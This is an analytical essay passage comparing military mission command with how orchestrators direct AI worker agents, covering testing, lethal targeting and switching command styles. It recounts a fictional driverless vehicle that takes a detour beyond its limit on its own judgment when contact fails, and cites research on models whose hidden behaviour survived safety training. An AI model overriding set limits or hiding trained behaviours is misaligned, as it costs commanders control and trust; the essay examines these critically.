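Armies give officers discretion because the officers share years of training, have a known character and answer personally for what they do. *Meaningful Human Command*, which proposes that soldiers command machines by intent, adopts an earlier researcher's assessment of which principles of mission command suit machines. In that assessment, competence and risk acceptance carry over; shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative carry over only in part; and mutual trust does not carry over. The paper replaces mutual trust with a commander's one-way confidence in how a machine behaves.

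Copies of a model have more training in common than any two officers, but this doesn't guarantee that they understand their orchestrator. Even among officers, Shattuck found no sign that longer service together helped. Common training also gives the copies common faults. Nichols points out that a flaw in a model can affect every agent that runs on it, whereas one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others.

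Character is harder to judge in a machine, because people easily read it into behavior that has another cause. *Meaningful Human Command* imagines a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might think it has bonded with the sergeant, but the cause is a quirk in its training that makes it favor familiar data. A worker that reports its doubts politely may likewise seem conscientious, but its orchestrator should check how often those doubts turn out to be justified.

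Punishment doesn't carry over to AI agents at all. A commander can take an agent off a mission, but Nichols points out that the agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols concludes that the human commander must take responsibility for all the risk.

Designers can test a worker far more thoroughly than an army can test a captain, because they can repeat a task thousands of times with the details changed. For example, they can have the worker convert 3,000 variants of the refund code in copies of the shop's system. At 50 cents per trial, this would cost $1,500. If a perfect checker found no errors, the designers could be about 95% confident that the error rate on work of that kind is below 0.1%. If the tests found a fault, they could correct or restrict every copy of the worker at once.

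Such tests cover only situations that somebody thought to include. Three thousand variants of the refund code would not reveal that the accounting software depends on error messages if none of them included that software. Some faults may also stay hidden during testing. Nichols cites research in which Anthropic trained models with a hidden behavior that survived later safety training. Testing can therefore give better evidence about familiar work than an officer's career does, but it gives much less evidence about surprises, which are the main reason armies give officers discretion.

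### Whether command by intent leaves room for human judgment

Nichols argues for commanding agents by intent because they may have to act when nobody can reach them. As a hobby, Nichols runs dozens of basement agents that hunt for underpriced computer hardware and keep working when their owner is away. This is weak evidence for military use, because nobody else audits the results and Nichols admits that the basement setup doesn't carry over to combat. The essay proposes year-long trials in which about six officers each command a unit of ten humans and many agents. The trials would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of lethal force.

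*Meaningful Human Command* illustrates the same idea with a fictional story. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to a field hospital and to put concealment ahead of speed. It must consult the commander if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle more visible, it slows down, which adds 2% to 3%, and reports the change. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves partway through the detour.

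The paper treats this as a success, and in the story it is. But the vehicle set aside a limit because it judged that the purpose mattered more, and an invented case can't show how often a real machine would judge correctly. The commander could have removed the doubt by adding one sentence to the order about what to do if nobody answered.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* opposes this kind of command for some lethal uses, such as combining sensor data to identify targets. The paper sets a modest minimum requirement that human judgment help explain why an outcome happened. If an agent interprets the commander's intent, chooses which sensors to consult, discards some of the evidence and decides when to involve a human, its decisions explain more about why a target was hit than the human's approval of the strike does. Even with a written rule about when to ask a human, the agent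 still has to interpret the rule.

One objection is that a human still makes the final decision. In response, the paper gives the case of a police officer who hands a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's selection of evidence explains why an innocent person faces trial. Another objection is that humans test the system in advance and can supervise it while it runs. The paper argues that testing is too remote from the particular outcome, and that no human could follow the agent's work in real time, so supervision would need another agent, which would also have to interpret things.

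The argument is convincing about final approvals, since a shop owner who approves a deletion after reading only a worker's summary is in much the same position as the prosecutor. The argument is less convincing as a claim that human judgment has no effect at all. If a commander forbids strikes in a certain area and software enforces the ban, the commander's judgment explains why nothing there was hit. Human subordinates reinterpret orders too, as Shattuck's company commanders did, and nobody concludes that their superiors' judgment had no effect. A defender of the paper could answer that a company commander who reinterprets an order still exercises human judgment, and that this judgment is lost when an agent takes over the job.

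The two sides are closer on practical measures. The paper calls a ban unrealistic and recommends new methods of testing, parts of the control software that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. Nichols and *Meaningful Human Command* also call for testing and firm limits. The two sides still disagree about whether those measures could ever make these agents acceptable for choosing targets. The paper's objection doesn't extend to payment code, because a human doesn't need to have chosen the structure of a refund function.

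### Switching between styles of command

Some military critics think commanders should not have a default style. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) proposes "flexive command", in which whoever understands the situation best and can still decide in time makes the decision. It distinguishes awareness (knowing what is happening) from understanding (knowing why and what to do about it). Sensors and networks are making awareness easier to get, but understanding remains rare, and the person who has it may be a staff officer far from the battle.

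Hill and Niemi ask how quickly decisions must be made, how complex the problems are, how much time and effort communication takes and how much damage a failure would do. Control should move up the hierarchy when the strategic risk is high, the problem is hard, learning from mistakes does a lot of damage or there are few operations to watch. It should move down when conditions change quickly, important local details don't fit into reports, communication is poor or many operations are running at once.

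During the Apollo 13 emergency, the astronauts relied on engineers on the ground to design a makeshift air filter because they could not design one themselves. In Normandy in 1944, a soldier had the idea of fitting tanks with metal prongs to break through hedgerows. The local commander let him try it, and it soon became standard. Hill and Niemi offer these examples as illustrations and call their concept nascent. They also dismiss the argument that officers resent close control, replying that defeat and death are worse for morale. Designers of AI systems have even less reason to consider morale.

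Miller wants soldiers to train in both decentralized command and the centralized style, which Australian doctrine calls prescriptive command, and to practice switching between them. He cites the scholar Michael Hunzeker, who found that armies in the First World War sometimes switched styles of fire control within a single day. Another scholar, Theo Farrell, suggests decentralizing to look for new solutions and centralizing to apply ones that already work.

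Researchers disagree about whether to centralize decisions when time is short. Supporters of mission command say local decisions are faster. Miller also cites work by Chanuwas Aswamenakul, Paul Smaldino and Tyler Marghetis, who argue that organizations under time pressure should centralize, because exploring many options improves a decision but takes longer. Both views can be right, because a worker decides faster when only it has the facts, and an orchestrator decides faster when it already has them and the workers would otherwise have to agree among themselves.

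The payment job could use both styles in turn. The orchestrator first lets three workers each convert the same refund function in their own way and compares the results. It then turns the best version into a conversion list for the remaining files. If the workers report that more than a few lines don't fit the list, the orchestrator drops it and lets them experiment again.

Agents can switch styles faster than soldiers can, because a new worker has no years of habit to overcome when it follows its brief. A worker that is already running still has the old instructions in its context and may mix them with the new ones, so it is often safer to replace it. The orchestrator should also number each version of the rules and have every worker cite the version it is using. Otherwise, some workers may wait for approvals they no longer need, or go ahead without approvals that are now required.
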